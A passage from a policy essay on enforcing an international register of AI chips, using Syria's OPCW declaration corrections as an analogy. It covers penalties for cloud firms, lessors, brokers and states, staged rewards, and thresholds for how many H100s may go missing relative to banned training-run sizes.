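The pattern of corrections is more informative than their number. An honest company will report some mistakes before anyone asks, while Syria's amendments followed the inspectors' findings. Honest mistakes should also go in both directions, with some chips missing from the list and others listed twice or still listed long after they were scrapped. Every change that the OPCW lists for Syria was an addition. Leaving an item out is an easier mistake than listing one that isn't there, so suppose that 80 per cent of honest corrections are additions. Even then, the chance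 that 17 independent corrections would all be additions is 0.8¹⁷, or about 2 per cent.

An authority could encourage early corrections by charging nothing for those made before a query or inspection. A holder that corrected its filing within five days of a query would pay a small late fee, and one whose error was found only in a recount would face an investigation. The limited amnesty for chips without papers would end after the first declarations, but early corrections would remain free.

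### Penalties and rewards

A fine on the cloud company has to outweigh what it could gain by cheating. At the A100 rental price cited earlier, which is probably low for an H100, 1,000 fully used chips would bring in about $23 million a year. The company could earn that lawfully with declared chips, so it gains from cheating only if customers pay extra for secrecy. If they paid double, it would gain another $23 million a year. With a 20 per cent chance of discovery in a year, the fine would have to exceed about $115 million. Seagate's $300 million settlement shows that American export law can produce penalties of that size. Suspending the company's purchases of new chips might deter it more, and an executive who had to sign each declaration personally would have a reason to check it.

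The firm that leases its chips from someone else is easier to persuade than to punish, because confiscating them would mainly hurt the lessor. The threat of confiscation would still be useful if it led lessors to check on their equipment, and a lease could let the lessor take the chips back after an unapproved move. Offering the firm free transport and rack space would remove its main reason to delay.

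A broker would lose its business if it lost its licence, but it might take that risk for one very profitable sale. The authority could therefore also require a deposit, which the broker would forfeit if it invented a buyer. Deliberate fraud should remain a crime.

States are the hardest to punish. Scher and colleagues suggest economic sanctions and visa bans for states that stay outside the agreement or break it, and security and access to AI infrastructure for those that join. Losing its vote did not make Assad's government comply, which had already survived far heavier sanctions. Cutting off new chips would hurt most countries more, though not the United States, and it would hurt China less as its own chip production grows.

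Rewards can work on a government that wants to cooperate. Under the original decision, Syria would regain its rights only once it had completed every measure on the list. In November 2025 the member states allowed the council to consider progress instead. The OPCW reported in May 2026 that Syria had not completed any of the measures, but Syria regained its rights on 9 July, soon after it corrected its declaration. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. A chip agreement could similarly restore a country's access to new chips in stages, since a complete account of old ones might take a decade.

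### How large a gap to accept

A percentage is a poor way to set how many chips may be missing. One per cent of the cloud company's stock is 500 chips, which could reach the training limit in 23 days, while one per cent of the leasing firm's is two chips. A fixed allowance for each site, such as 16 missing chips, would be fairer. The authority also needs a limit for the whole country, because if 200 sites each lost 16 chips, the 3,200 missing chips could together reach the training limit in less than four days.

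That limit depends on what the register is for and how soon investigators would find a hidden cluster. Scaling the formula above gives the largest number of H100s that could go missing without allowing a banned run to finish before discovery, even if one group had all of them.

| Smallest banned training run | If investigators need 30 days | If they need a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's draft) | 390 | 32 |
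| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | 320 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 39,000 | 3,200 |

The imaginary country with a gap of 25,000 chips would pass only one of these six tests. Even an estimated gap of zero would not be enough on its own, because the estimate had a standard error of about 8,400 chips. In practice, missing chips are scattered and many are scrap, so the table is stricter than it needs to be on any given day. Over time it will become too lenient if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability.

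No first declaration is likely to meet the standard needed for a halt. Baker recommends starting with an incomplete verification system whose powers governments can quickly expand, and observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. A chip authority could start the same way. In the first year it would list every missing chip but open full inquiries only into gaps above, say, 1,000 chips at one holder. It could lower that threshold to 100 in the second year and 16 in the third, as serial numbers helped resolve the old cases. Until then, governments could not rely on the register to enforce a halt, and would need to allow for the missing chips when setting the limit on training.
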